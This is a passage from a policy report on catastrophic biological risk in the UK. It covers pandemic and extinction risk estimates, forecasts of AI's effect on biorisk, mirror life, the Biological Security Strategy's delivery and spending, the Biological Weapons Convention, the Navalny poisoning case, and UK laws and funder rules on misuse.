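The total also depends heavily on a guess about how often the billion-death event happens. If it happened once in a million years instead of once in 10,000, the total would fall to about a ninth of its original size, and we couldn't tell the two cases apart from a century of records. A rare catastrophe can therefore deserve more attention than its absence from the record suggests, but a large expected toll is only as credible as the estimated probability of the worst event.

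Millett and Snyder-Beattie took this problem to its limit by estimating the chance that an engineered pandemic or biological weapons would lead to human extinction. They used three methods:

| Method | Yearly chance of extinction |
|---|---|
| Survey of people at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks | About 1 in 5,000 |
| Risk assessment of research on potential pandemic pathogens | 1 in 60 million to 1 in 1.25 million |
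| Power laws for the size of terrorist attacks and wars | 1 in 2 million to 1 in 700,000 |

Participants in the survey estimated the risk of extinction directly, and their median estimate for an engineered pandemic was 2 per cent by 2100. The survey deserves the least weight of the three because it was informal and people who attend a conference on catastrophic risks are likely to be more worried than other experts.

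The second method began with a consultancy's estimate that accidents in US research had a 0.002 to 0.1 per cent chance of starting a pandemic each year. Millett and Snyder-Beattie doubled this to include deliberate misuse and multiplied it by four to cover the rest of the world. They then assumed that one such pandemic in 10,000 would lead to extinction, a number they call "somewhat arbitrary". The pandemic estimate is useful evidence, but the step to extinction is a guess, and any error in it changes the final result by the same factor.

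For terrorism, the third method used an α of 0.5 and one attack a year. The chance that an attack kills more than five billion people is then 5,000,000,000^(−0.5), or about 1 in 70,000, and a tenth of such attacks were assumed to lead to extinction. But the data behind α include chemical attacks, and chemicals cannot spread from person to person. The attacks in the data also caused at most thousands of casualties each, so a curve fitted to them is weak evidence about an attack that kills most of humanity.

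Whether prevention looks worth the money depends largely on the method used to estimate the risk. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed that a $250 billion programme to strengthen health systems worldwide would cut extinction risk by 1 per cent over a century. If future generations count in full, the programme is good value even at the lowest risk estimate, because extinction would prevent an enormous number of future lives. If governments discount future benefits, as finance ministries usually do, only the survey estimate puts the cost below $100,000 per year of healthy life, a common benchmark for health spending in rich countries. With the other two methods, the cost is between $110,000 and $16 million.

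### What forecasters think AI would change

The largest study of expert opinion on AI and biological weapons is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, from July 2025. The institute asked 46 experts in biosecurity and laboratory biology, and 22 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, about an epidemic in 2028 that people cause and that kills more than 100,000. The experts' median answers were:

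| Assumption | Chance in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make a live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with safeguards on AI models and compulsory DNA screening | 0.4% |

The safeguards were a requirement to keep the most capable models' weights private, measures to stop users from bypassing the models' restrictions, and a legal duty on synthesis companies to check customers and orders. The experts thought these together would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk.

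Most experts expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but the institute found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. This does not mean that the risk is now 1.5 per cent. The experts may have assumed that any system good enough to pass the test would also be very useful in a laboratory, and might have revised that belief on learning how early a model passed. They also gave a slightly lower risk if half of non-experts could actually make a virus, which is odd because that would be much more dangerous than a high test score. The difference may be noise, but it suggests that these answers are good only for rough comparisons.

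A 2026 update, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* by Parry, Williams and colleagues, tested whether new evidence changed forecasts. It surveyed 77 forecasters during a laboratory trial that compared novices who had access to language models with novices who had only the internet. The event they forecast was slightly broader this time, as $1 trillion of damage also counted. After learning that the language-model group had done no better, 65 of the forecasters answered again. The median forecast for 2028 fell from 0.3 per cent in the first survey to 0.2 per cent in the second. Asked to imagine a later trial in which language models made novices five times as successful, the forecasters gave a median of 0.7 per cent.

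The medians don't show how much the forecasters disagreed. In the first survey, a quarter of them gave 0.005 per cent or less and a quarter gave 1 per cent or more, a 200-fold range. The range narrowed in the second survey, but by then they had seen each other's forecasts as well as the trial results, so some may simply have moved towards the group.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates the yearly chance that someone deliberately causes an epidemic, counting only individuals and very small groups. Righetti multiplies the number of people with the necessary skills by the share who would try, the share whom nobody would stop and the chance that the disease would spread widely. If AI substantially improved both laboratory skills and attack planning, and nobody added safeguards, he estimates that the yearly chance would rise from 0.15 to 1.0 per cent,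 and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. His 90 per cent range for the 1.0 per cent figure is 0.15 to 13 per cent. Eleven reviewers gave a median of 0.6 per cent.

The advantage of this model is that a critic can dispute one number at a time. But its agreement with the Forecasting Research Institute's results is weaker support than it seems, because Righetti co-authored the institute's study and the institute helped run his survey.

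Both studies also leave the largest events mostly unexplored. An epidemic that killed 100,000 people worldwide would be much smaller than COVID-19. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* summarises an earlier tournament, held in 2022, in which 169 forecasters did consider global catastrophe and extinction. Both the experts and the superforecasters thought biological risk was less likely than AI or nuclear weapons to cause either.

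### The record of attacks and the case for scepticism

Sceptics first point out that biological attackers have done little harm. Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite a review that found 24 biological crimes between 1990 and 2015 and 42 terrorist incidents between 1972 and 2014, including hoaxes and threats. Together these killed six people, five of them in the anthrax attacks of 2001. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with money, scientists and a wish to kill on a vast scale, tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s and failed. It turned to a nerve agent, which killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo underground.

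States have done more harm, but less than the size of their programmes might suggest. At least one government had an offensive programme in most years of the twentieth century, and historians have recorded 18 uses or possible uses between 1915 and 2000. Japanese attacks on Chinese towns caused an average of 330 casualties, and one led to an outbreak that killed an estimated 30,000 people. Iraq ran a programme for 16 years and never used the weapons it made. But a government may hold back for fear of retaliation or of infecting its own people, so non-use is poor evidence that such weapons are hard to make. The Soviet programme made pathogens more virulent and resistant to treatment.

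A common explanation for the failures of small groups is that they lacked tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people gain by doing a task and find hard to put into words. A beginner may not learn from a written protocol what healthy cells look like or which small mistake ruined an experiment. If this is the main obstacle, more online information will not help an attacker much, and neither will a chatbot that only repeats it. The 2025 laboratory trial supports the sceptics on this point, at least for the models of that time. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), researchers from AI companies and universities argued that anyone who claims AI raises the risk needs a sound account of how, and a robust way to test that account.

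The main reply is that the record comes from a time when DNA synthesis was expensive and AI could not answer a beginner's questions. Few people have had both the skill and the wish to start an epidemic, though Millett and Snyder-Beattie mention two groups with the wish, Aum Shinrikyo and an environmental group that advocated human extinction through engineered viruses. If technology gave many more people the skill, the number with both could rise quickly, and past attacks would be a poor guide to future risk. A lack of tacit knowledge may also be less of a barrier if an AI system can look at a failed experiment and suggest what went wrong.

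Even if nothing had changed, the historical record could not rule out a serious risk. If the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack were 0.3 per cent, the probability of seeing none in 50 years would be 86 per cent. At 1.5 per cent a year, it would still be 47 per cent. Fifty years without a catastrophic attack is therefore evidence that the risk was not very high, but it barely helps to distinguish between these two figures.

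But experts have been too pessimistic before. Righetti cites a 2005 survey in which they put the chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years at 50 per cent. No biological attack caused mass casualties in that time. The sceptics have the stronger argument about the past, but their case for the future depends on whether laboratory skill remains scarce. Repeated trials with newer models can test that, so they are more useful than another count of old attacks.

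### Mirror life, a risk with no precedent

Many biological molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms that are mirror images. Life on Earth uses almost entirely left-handed amino acids in its proteins and right-handed sugars in its DNA. A mirror organism would use right-handed amino acids and left-handed sugars instead. Nobody has made one, and none is known in nature, so there are no past outbreaks to extrapolate from.

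Immune systems recognise germs partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might not respond to a mirror bacterium. Animals, plants and rival microbes could all lack defences against it. In January 2025 Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, chaired a meeting of experts on mirror life. The Government Office for Science's *Mirror life* (2025), which records their views and is not a statement of policy, explains why the danger is hard to judge. The difference in shape that could hide a mirror bacterium from the immune system might also stop it from invading cells or using much of the food in a body. But some nutrients are identical to their mirror images, so the bacterium could still use them, and even a little growth could do harm. The participants thought that photosynthetic mirror organisms might be the most serious threat, because they could make their own food. They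 considered mirror viruses less feasible, since a virus needs the machinery of a natural cell to reproduce.

There was some consensus at the meeting that mirror organisms are at least decades away, because scientists cannot yet build even an ordinary cell from scratch, but participants did not rule out a breakthrough that would make them possible sooner. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* estimates 10 to 30 years. Both timescales fall outside the register's five-year window, so the official method would give mirror life a negligible likelihood even if scientists were certain to create it in 2045.

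Waiting for better evidence about mirror organisms is unusually risky. The experts concluded that people will not understand many of the dangers unless somebody makes one, and that current disease surveillance could not detect one. Nobody could treat a whole ecosystem, although some existing antibiotics might treat an infected patient.

But preventing mirror life may mean giving up relatively little if governments act before anyone depends on it. Most of the medical promise lies in individual mirror molecules, which cannot reproduce and can make longer-lasting drugs. The main loss would be the chance that mirror bacteria could one day manufacture those molecules cheaply. The experts opposed a ban on all research, but wanted funders, researchers and governments to agree on guidelines that prevent self-replicating mirror organisms. One option they raised was to limit the length of mirror DNA,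 which would allow work on short strands for medicine but stop anyone from assembling a complete mirror genome.

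## The Biological Security Strategy and what it has delivered

The Biological Security Strategy is the government's main plan for reducing catastrophic biological risk. It aims to make the UK resilient to a range of biological threats and a world leader in responsible innovation by 2030. As stated, the aim includes no measure of success for either part, such as a maximum time to detect an outbreak, so people could reasonably disagree in 2030 about whether the UK had achieved it.

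### How the strategy is meant to work

The UK government's 2023 Biological Security Strategy groups 15 outcomes under four "pillars", which roughly follow the course of an outbreak. Most of the outcomes describe something the country should be able to do.

| Pillar | Purpose | Outcomes | Example, with its owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understand | Know what the threats are and how ready the country is | 4 | Regular exercises (Cabinet Office) |
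| Prevent | Stop threats from emerging or from reaching the UK | 4 | A border that keeps out diseases and pests (Home Office) |
| Detect | Find and identify outbreaks early | 3 | A surveillance network for people, animals and plants (UKHSA) |
| Respond | Limit the harm and get back to normal | 4 | Cleaning up a contaminated area (Defra) |

Three "enablers" support all four pillars: leadership and coordination, a strong science base and life sciences industry, and international work. The strategy lists departments' more specific commitments under each heading and sorts them into short, medium and long term.

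Only one of the 15 outcomes has a numerical target, which is for the UK to be able to scale up the discovery and development of vaccines and treatments within 100 days. The first COVID-19 vaccine took about eleven months. The clean-up outcome covers only small and medium-sized incidents, and no other outcome covers clean-up after a large one.

The lead minister is the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster, a senior minister in the Cabinet Office, who chairs meetings of ministers and is supposed to report to Parliament every year. Below the minister, a senior responsible officer oversees the strategy and brings together officials from the departments and the devolved governments. A coordination unit in the Cabinet Office tracks their progress. Departments' chief scientific advisers advise on the science, and ministers also wanted them to convene a board of outside experts, innovators and investors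 to challenge the people in charge.

### Why the 2018 version fell short

The four pillars date from 2018, when the UK government's system for making departments act on them was much weaker. It had a board made up of directors, who are senior civil servants but not the most senior, from 13 departments and agencies and from the devolved administrations. The board was supposed to report through the Security Minister to a subcommittee of the National Security Council, where senior ministers discuss security. The government's chief scientific adviser was to monitor the results.

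*Biosecurity and national security* (2020), by the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy, examined how this system performed during COVID-19. It found that the board had met only twice in more than two years, although a working group below it had met about 12 times. Ministers had not re-established the subcommittee after the December 2019 general election, so the board had nobody to report to during the pandemic. Patrick Vallance, then chief scientific adviser, told the committee that his role was to review and comment on an annual progress report. The committee concluded that there was a "striking absence" of strategic leadership.

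The 2018 strategy had the right pillars, but the government had not built the capabilities they required. "Detect" was one of the four, yet the committee found that the government had not seriously considered how to scale up testing and contact tracing in a large outbreak. In 2016 officials had rehearsed an influenza pandemic in Exercise Cygnus and concluded that the country's plans could not cope with a severe one, but the strategy did not mention the exercise.

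The Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy wanted a Cabinet Office task force to check departments' work, multi-year ring-fenced funding for preparedness, and a national centre of expertise on biosecurity. It also asked for an action plan that gave each main commitment a timescale, a responsible team, resources and a measure of progress. Ministers accepted none of these outright in their reply, which the committee published in *Biosecurity and national security* (2021). They defended assigning each risk to a lead department and said it would be unwise to commit to a new approach before all the lessons of the pandemic had been learned. They said an action plan would "likely" follow.

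The 2023 strategy met several of these demands. A Cabinet minister took charge, the coordination unit was a version of the task force, and there was an implementation plan. But the published summary of that plan has no budgets and hardly any targets. In *Response to the UK Government's refreshed Biological Security Strategy (BSS)*, Rose, Nelson and colleagues (2023) welcomed the new leadership and named owners, and asked for milestones and measurable targets for every outcome by September 2023. Rose works at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank that had advised the government on the strategy.

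Officials later created a set of measures for each outcome but keep them internal. Ministers argued in 2021 that detailed information about weaknesses could help an attacker, which is a reason for some secrecy. That reason is much weaker for figures such as the number of hospitals with a new test, which the government already publishes.

### What the government promised and what it did

Ministers had promised to report every year, but the first implementation report came out in July 2025 and covered two years. In it, the UK government listed 17 short-term commitments and counted all as delivered. Some were real changes, such as setting up the coordination unit and publishing contingency plans for invasive species. Many others were preparation for later work, including "scoping" a surveillance network, auditing the country's microbial forensics and drawing up a roadmap towards response plans.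 Others, such as making it easier for departments to share data, had no clear point of completion.

The perfect score is therefore compatible with a less flattering judgement made two months earlier in *A New National Purpose*, a Tony Blair Institute paper. Blair and Hague (2025) called the strategy world-leading but said its first year had gone more slowly than expected. They thought Starmer's government was trying to get it back on track.

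The 2025 report also contained 30 ambitions for the following year, which makes it possible to compare promises with results. Only one of the 30 had a numerical target for a service. Several more named a product or event that outsiders could check, and these are the clearest cases:

| Ambition in July 2025 | Position in July 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hold a national pandemic exercise in the autumn | Held, as Exercise Pegasus | Met |
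| Publish a new pandemic strategy | Published in March 2026 | Met |
| Set up a service to help departments share data | In operation | Met |
| Expand rapid genetic testing for severe lung infections from 10 to "up to 30" NHS trusts | 18 sites | Partly met |
| Develop a standard procedure for microbial forensics | Draft guidance | Partly met |
| Hold exercises on foot-and-mouth disease and African horse sickness | Foot-and-mouth exercise held, none reported on horse sickness | Partly met |
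| Make progress on hiring the main suppliers for UKHSA's new laboratories | Search for a main contractor yet to begin | Not met |
| Agree an international system for sharing pathogen samples | Negotiations continuing | Not met |

The target for genetic testing was "up to 30" trusts, a wording that can hide a shortfall because any smaller number technically meets it. If the aim was 30, the programme added eight of the 20 places it needed. The UK government also switched from counting trusts to counting sites. One trust can run several hospitals, so the 18 sites may belong to fewer than 18 trusts. The service seems useful where it operates, with diagnosis taking seven hours on average, compared with two to three days for standard tests. The new target is 30 active sites by mid-2027, a year later than the original deadline.

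The government did best at things it could achieve by writing a document or bringing officials together. It was slower when it needed hospitals, builders or other countries to act. It also postponed a difficult decision of its own, whether to make the guidance on screening orders for synthetic DNA legally binding. Ministers said in 2025 that they would do so if necessary, but a year later they had not decided whether it was.

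Ministers say they are on track to deliver all the medium-term commitments by 2028. Almost any activity would fulfil some of these, such as the commitment to "further develop the UK's microbial forensics capability". The ambitions for 2026–27 are a little easier to check. They include adding more than 70 datasets to a catalogue that now has 49, drafting a bill that would give ministers powers for any kind of pandemic, and having the national microbial forensics network ready to declare a basic working capability in 2027.

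King's College London's *Two years on, Britain's Biological Security Strategy makes strides* gives the most favourable outside verdict, concluding that delivery has mostly matched ambition despite a change of government and a weak economy. That seems fair for the period up to 2025, but the researchers were commenting on the government's own account of its progress and had no separate evidence of how well the new systems would work in a crisis.

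They also criticised the strategy for relying too much on technology and treating research on human behaviour as secondary. Tests and vaccines do little good if frightened people refuse them, and it is late to start studying why they might once an outbreak has begun. The government has partly addressed this criticism. Behavioural scientists helped to design Exercise Pegasus, and officials plan to use focus groups to prepare a campaign about bringing food and plants across the border. But these projects are small compared with the laboratories, on which the government is spending most of the new money.

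### Where the money is going

When ministers launched the strategy in 2023, they said the government was spending £1.5 billion a year to support it. Rose and colleagues could not tell whether any of this money was new. Five years earlier, ministers had described spending on biological risks as "hundreds of millions" a year, so either spending had grown a lot or they were counting more things. Officials have since assessed all biosecurity spending in detail, but ministers gave no total in either implementation report.

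The largest project is a group of three government laboratory sites. According to the UK Government's *Network of National Biosecurity Centres*, a centre qualifies if the UK depends on it for biosecurity, other countries rely on it too, and it can help in the front line of an incident, for example with laboratories for the most dangerous organisms. In July 2026 ministers put the investment at more than £1.83 billion:

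| Site | Agency | Money | Stage in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weybridge, Surrey | APHA | £1 billion | Design nearly final, main contractor appointed, work begun on interim laboratories |
| Porton Down, Wiltshire | Dstl | £580 million | Funding announced |
| Harlow, Essex | UKHSA | £250 million during this Parliament | Business case awaiting final approval |

The government's list of achievements gives the third site as Harwell, which looks like a mistake for Harlow, where the rest of the document places UKHSA's new laboratories. Harwell, in Oxfordshire, is where Moderna opened a vaccine factory in 2025.

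More than half of the £1.83 billion was no longer new by 2026. Ministers had announced the Weybridge centre in March 2025, and that year's implementation report had already given a figure of "over £1bn" for the network. They announced the £580 million for Porton Down in the past year. The earlier figure may have included the £250 million, but ministers did not break it down. Newly announced money is therefore between £580 million and £830 million, or roughly a third to just under a half of the total.

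The laboratories will also do less for the 2030 goal than the size of the investment suggests. The first new facilities at Weybridge should open from 2027, but the full centre will not be working until 2034, four years after the UK is supposed to have become resilient. In a serious outbreak in 2030, scientists would still have to use some of the old buildings. The country will still need to identify animal diseases in the 2040s, so the delay is no reason not to build the centre.

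The network is also rather different from the national centre that the parliamentary committee wanted in 2020, which would have been a single body that advised on policy and contributed to the national risk assessment. So far the network is mainly three building projects belonging to three agencies. In July 2026, the capabilities they will share had still not been agreed.

A much smaller sum, £15 million, comes from the Integrated Security Fund, which pays for work on national security across departments. The money is meant to turn promising technology into services that departments use. One project tested sewage at 31 sites for 12 priority pathogens. Others will send vets to advise poultry farms on bird flu, collect data on drug resistance from private veterinary laboratories, and check meat imported for use in raw pet food. Ministers listed £15 million from the fund as an achievement in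 both 2025 and 2026. The amount and purpose are the same, so this is probably one sum announced twice.

The 2026 report includes other large figures that are easy to mistake for biosecurity budgets. The government counts £606 million a year of health research funding towards the goal of vaccines in 100 days, but this pays for research facilities and staff who mostly work on other diseases. The £2 billion for its life sciences industry plan is largely meant to support economic growth. Both would help in a pandemic, as the COVID-19 vaccines showed, but neither is a good measure of how much the government spends on preparing for one.

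Funding more specific to biological threats includes about £1 billion for health protection under the new pandemic strategy and £2 million for a competition to develop new technology. A further £115 million is for defence against threats from AI, but only part of it is for biosecurity. Burnham's ministers could still change any of these plans.

### Whether divided ownership helps

The committee accepted in 2020 that there were good reasons to make one department responsible for each risk. Parliament then knows whom to hold to account, and the department has a reason to take planning seriously. But preparedness then competes with the department's daily business, as Mark Sedwill, then the national security adviser, acknowledged to the committee. Jonathan Shaw, a major general who had worked with the government's crisis committee, compared Whitehall to a Polo mint, with a hole in the middle.

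Departments owned most of the work under both strategies, so comparing the two gives some idea of how much central oversight matters. The 2018 board met twice in over two years. Its successor meets every quarter and consists of directors general, one rank above the previous board's members. Far more has happened since 2023, which suggests that weak central oversight was a bigger problem than the division of work among departments. But COVID-19 had also made ministers take biological risk much more seriously, which would probably have led to some progress under almost any structure.

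The Cabinet Office still has limited power, because it can call meetings and chase progress but departments control most of the money. The outcomes it owns, such as exercises and data sharing, have gone fairly well, while UKHSA's laboratories have fallen behind. This is only weak evidence that the difference comes from who owns each outcome, since a high-security laboratory is much harder to deliver than an exercise. King's College London found that the 2025 report gave little detail on how bodies as different as UKHSA, Dstl and the Foreign Office would work together in practice.

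Blair and Hague wanted a more centralised system, in which a national biosecurity adviser would lead a small team of industry experts in the Cabinet Office. Two months later ministers reported that the Cabinet Office already had a taskforce of officials and outside experts. An adviser might give the work a higher profile, but without a budget would still have to persuade departments to pay for it. The committee's proposal to ring-fence money addresses this more directly, because departments could not spend their preparedness budgets on more immediate problems. They would have less flexibility when those problems really were more urgent, but that seems worth accepting to prepare for rare catastrophes, because there will nearly always be something more immediate.

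Outside scrutiny also looks weaker than ministers intended. Penny Mordaunt, then a Cabinet Office minister, told the committee in 2020 that departments should not "mark their own homework". In 2023 Rose and colleagues especially welcomed the plan for an external advisory board, which they saw as a form of audit. The government did not mention this board in either implementation report. The board may have met without publicity, since ministers keep some of the work secret. The chief scientific advisers meet every quarter, but they work for the departments whose plans they examine. A panel of experts from industry and universities also meets, but it advises only on responsible innovation.

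Another weakness of dividing ownership between departments is that a department can disappear, as DSIT is about to. The strategy outcome that DSIT is responsible for includes deciding whether to make DNA screening compulsory, which ministers had promised to settle by July 2027.

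## Laws on weapons, dangerous pathogens and risky research

A law requiring DNA screening would add to controls that date back half a century. A treaty binds governments, criminal and safety laws bind people who handle dangerous organisms in the UK, and funders attach conditions to the experiments they pay for. Most of these rules apply to physical things, such as a flask of bacteria, and work less well when the danger lies in a design or a set of instructions.

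### The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention

The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention of 1972, in force since 1975, bans states from developing, producing, stockpiling or acquiring biological weapons. It covers any agent or toxin of a type or in a quantity that has no peaceful justification, rather than a fixed list, so it applies to newly designed viruses as well as to known agents such as anthrax. But a vaccine laboratory can legally hold an agent that would be illegal in a weapons plant, so an inspector would have to judge what the agent is for as well as what it is.

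The Convention has no inspectors. In the 1990s governments began negotiating a protocol that would have provided them, but the talks collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. American officials argued that inspections would miss cheats and expose commercial and defence secrets. Cheats would indeed be hard to catch, because the equipment that makes vaccines can also grow weapons, whereas a nuclear weapons programme needs large, distinctive plants. A state can also destroy a stockpile and regrow it from a small sample. Inspections would still be useful, because even a modest chance of discovery makes a large programme riskier to run. The Soviet Union greatly expanded its programme after signing the Convention, and other governments had no right to inspect it.

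Governments are supposed to send each other annual reports on matters such as their high-containment laboratories and unusual outbreaks. Many do not, and nobody verifies the reports that are sent. The UK government paid for the electronic system that handles the reports.

A government that suspects a violation has two formal options (Lieber Institute, *The Alleged Poisoning of Alexei Navalny*, 2026). It can ask for voluntary consultations under Article V, or complain to the UN Security Council under Article VI. Russia, China, the United States, France and the UK each have a veto on the Council. Russia made such a complaint about American biosecurity programmes in Ukraine, and the Council rejected it.

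In 2022 the Convention's members set up a working group to strengthen it. The UK has argued for a permanent system of scientific advice because members now review the science mainly at conferences held every five years. That is a long gap when AI models change within months. Under the current draft, experts serving as individuals would report to governments every year and could form temporary groups on particular subjects.

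The working group decides by consensus, so one delegation can block the whole package. According to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of daily reports by Richard Guthrie, delegations had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 per cent of the text by the end of August. This makes a deal look closer than it was, because all the agreement is provisional. On the first day of the August session, delegations reopened paragraphs they had already accepted in informal talks.

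The hardest dispute in the remaining text is over transfers of equipment and materials. Exporting countries want to decide for themselves whether a sale might help a weapons programme, and importing countries want to be able to challenge refusals. Russia and Iran have raised objections in recent sessions. In August the United States alone resisted wording on the regional balance of experts. It also opposed letting donors outside the Convention, such as the EU, pay for cooperation projects.

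CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025) recorded that the group had already failed to adopt a report in December 2025. Its last session opened on 7 December 2026 with five days to finish. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat* reported that António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, urged delegates to reach consensus that week and warned that AI and other tools were making biology's destructive power more accessible. If they agree, the Review Conference in 2027 can set up the advisory system; the following conference is not due until 2032. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that the whole process might implode without a deal.

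Even a deal would not bring inspections, because the draft provides only for another working group on verification. In August, delegations still disagreed about whether any arrangements that group discussed could be legally binding. The advisory system is the more realistic gain, since it could help governments learn sooner that a technology had become dangerous. However, NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) points out that new mechanisms will matter only if states provide the money and expertise to use them.

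### Investigating attacks and controlling exports

The UN Secretary-General can investigate an alleged biological or chemical attack without going through the Security Council. Under the Secretary-General's Mechanism, he sends specialists from a roster of government nominees. The UK government helps to fund the Mechanism and plans to pay for more training and to recruit experts from under-represented regions. The Mechanism covers the use of weapons but not their development or storage. Investigators also need access to the site, which a government that attacked people on its own territory could refuse.

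Export controls are meant to stop weapons programmes earlier, by denying them materials and equipment. The Australia Group is an informal forum of about 40 countries and the EU that agree on common lists of agents, equipment and technology. Each member requires exporters to get a licence for anything on the lists, and enforces this through its own customs and courts. Russia and China are not members. The UK has presented papers to the group on the risks from AI, and wants additional controls on some toxins, equipment and technologies.

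The British export control list covers software and technology as well as physical goods, as the University of Manchester reminded its researchers in *Changes to Export Control Regulations* (2026) after an update in December 2025. Emailing controlled know-how abroad can therefore require a licence. But the rules generally exempt basic scientific research and information already in the public domain, so they have little effect on openly published results.

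The UK also proposed and helped set up a G7 working group on biological weapons, which deals with new technology and practical ways to reinforce the ban. Seven allies can probably agree faster than the Convention's members, but they cannot bind the countries that worry them most. The UK spent more than £5 million on projects in 52 countries in the year to July 2026, including workshops on joining and implementing the Convention. One longer project in Africa, which it ran with Canada, the United States and Italy, led three more states to join and helped 18 states with legislation.

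### The Navalny case

On 14 February 2026 the UK, Sweden, France, Germany and the Netherlands accused Russia of killing Alexei Navalny with a toxin. They said national laboratories had confirmed epibatidine, a toxin found in South American frogs, in samples from his body. They also said the Russian state had the means, motive and opportunity to give it to him, because he was in a Russian prison when he died (Government of Sweden, *Joint statement by The UK, Sweden, France, Germany, and The Netherlands*, 2026).

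The first step is a laboratory finding, while the second is a strong inference, since few other people could have reached him. The statement contains no laboratory data that outside scientists could check. Russia says he died of natural causes, and it rejected the accusation in a note to the chemical weapons watchdog, the Kyiv Post's *‘Absurd Insinuations’* reported.

A toxin is both a product of living things and a poisonous chemical, so it falls under both the Biological Weapons Convention and the Chemical Weapons Convention. The five governments alleged violations of both treaties, but formally notified only the head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which has inspectors and legal powers. By July 2026 the UK had also presented the findings to the members of the Biological Weapons Convention, but that treaty has no inspectors and no organisation with legal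 powers to investigate.

The OPCW's powers have also had little effect so far. A member state can demand a "challenge inspection" of another, and the organisation's Executive Council can suspend a state's rights. The February statement did not invoke the inspection procedure. In March, the UK Government's *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* condemned Russia. The Washington think tank FDD (2026) wrote that Russia had faced no meaningful penalty through the OPCW. The five states can still impose their own sanctions, but these depend on how much each is willing to sacrifice.

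Governments could not take the chemical route if a state used a contagious virus, because a virus is not a toxic chemical. They would have only the Security Council, the UN Secretary-General's Mechanism and their own intelligence services, so the rules are weakest for the kind of weapon that could cause a catastrophe.

British ministers also said that Russia had not renounced biological weapons, according to The Insider. Their claim is legally sound if the toxin finding is right, because the Convention covers toxins. But it is not evidence that Russia has weapons that spread from person to person.

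### UK law on weapons and dangerous organisms

The *Biological Weapons Act 1974* turns the Convention's ban into a crime that anyone can commit. The maximum sentence is life imprisonment, and the Act also covers what British people and companies do abroad. Since 2001 it has also been an offence to transfer an agent to somebody if you have reason to believe that it will not be used for peaceful purposes. Other laws regulate legitimate laboratories:

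| Law | Main requirement | Who checks | What falls outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Act 1974 | Nobody may make, hold or transfer an agent or toxin without a peaceful purpose | Police, once they suspect a crime | Routine inspection of laboratories |
| Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001, Part 7 | Sites must notify the Home Office before holding listed pathogens or toxins, and must secure them | Home Office and police | Unlisted agents |
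| Control of Substances Hazardous to Health Regulations 2002 | Employers must protect staff from hazardous agents | HSE | Deliberate misuse of research |
| Specified Animal Pathogens Order 2008 | Nobody may hold a listed animal pathogen without a licence | HSE, on behalf of Defra and the devolved governments | Unlisted pathogens, including those already endemic in the UK |
| Genetically Modified Organisms (Contained Use) Regulations 2014 | Laboratories must assess the risk of modified organisms and contain them to match | HSE | Designs nobody has built, and what others do with published results |

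The 1974 Act is broad but largely reactive. In January 2025 Axel Rudakubana, who had murdered three girls in Southport the previous summer, pleaded guilty to producing a toxin in breach of the Act. Police found the toxin only when they searched his home after the murders. The public inquiry into the attack led the government to consider regulating plants from which people can extract lethal toxins. Such plants can remain on open sale even when the toxin itself is on a control list.

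Part 7 of the *Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001* is designed to prevent theft and misuse of listed substances. Police can demand to know how a laboratory protects them and order improvements. They can inspect after giving two working days' notice, or sooner with a warrant in some cases. They can also require a list of everyone with access. The laboratory must then keep everyone else out and normally wait 30 days before admitting anyone it adds to the list. The Home Secretary can bar an individual on national security grounds or order the laboratory to dispose of a substance. An occupier who ignores these duties without a reasonable excuse faces up to five years in prison. Ministers extended the system to animal pathogens in 2007.

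All these powers depend on Schedule 5, the Act's list of pathogens and toxins. Ministers can add an agent only if they are satisfied that terrorists could use it to endanger life or seriously harm people's health, and both Houses of Parliament must approve the change. These limits are reasonable for a law that carries prison sentences, but they mean the list will always lag behind the science, and a newly designed pathogen could exist for months before the security rules applied to it.

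The contained use rules are better suited to new organisms, because a laboratory has to assess whatever it modifies. But the rules are designed for safety, so an assessor considers what would happen if the organism infected a worker or escaped, and has much less reason to consider how someone could misuse the published method. Licences and inspections also do not prevent every accident. Foot-and-mouth virus escaped from Pirbright in 2007, although both organisations there were licensed to handle it.

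### How funders and advisers handle misuse

Funders can consider misuse before an experiment begins. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of British science, sets out its rules in its *Policy statement on biological and biomedical research with potential misuse risk*, last updated in June 2026. The rules apply to everything it funds, at home or abroad. According to UKRI's *How BBSRC and MRC manage risks of research misuse*, two of its research councils published the original version in 2015 and revised it because engineering biology, AI and public concerns had changed.

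The statement covers research that is meant to be beneficial but could cause harm through misuse or accident. Its examples include experiments that alter which species a pathogen infects, sharing data on dangerous sequences, and work towards mirror organisms. They also include using AI to redesign genes that make a pathogen harmful, and AI systems that design experiments without human intervention.

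Applicants must answer a question about these risks, weigh them against the benefits, and consider safer ways to get the same result. Reviewers can raise concerns, and UKRI may then seek more expert advice, require a formal risk assessment or attach conditions to the grant. Scientists must report any significant increase in risk during the project. UKRI promises that declaring a risk will not count against an application, which is sensible because applicants would declare less if they thought honesty could lose them funding.

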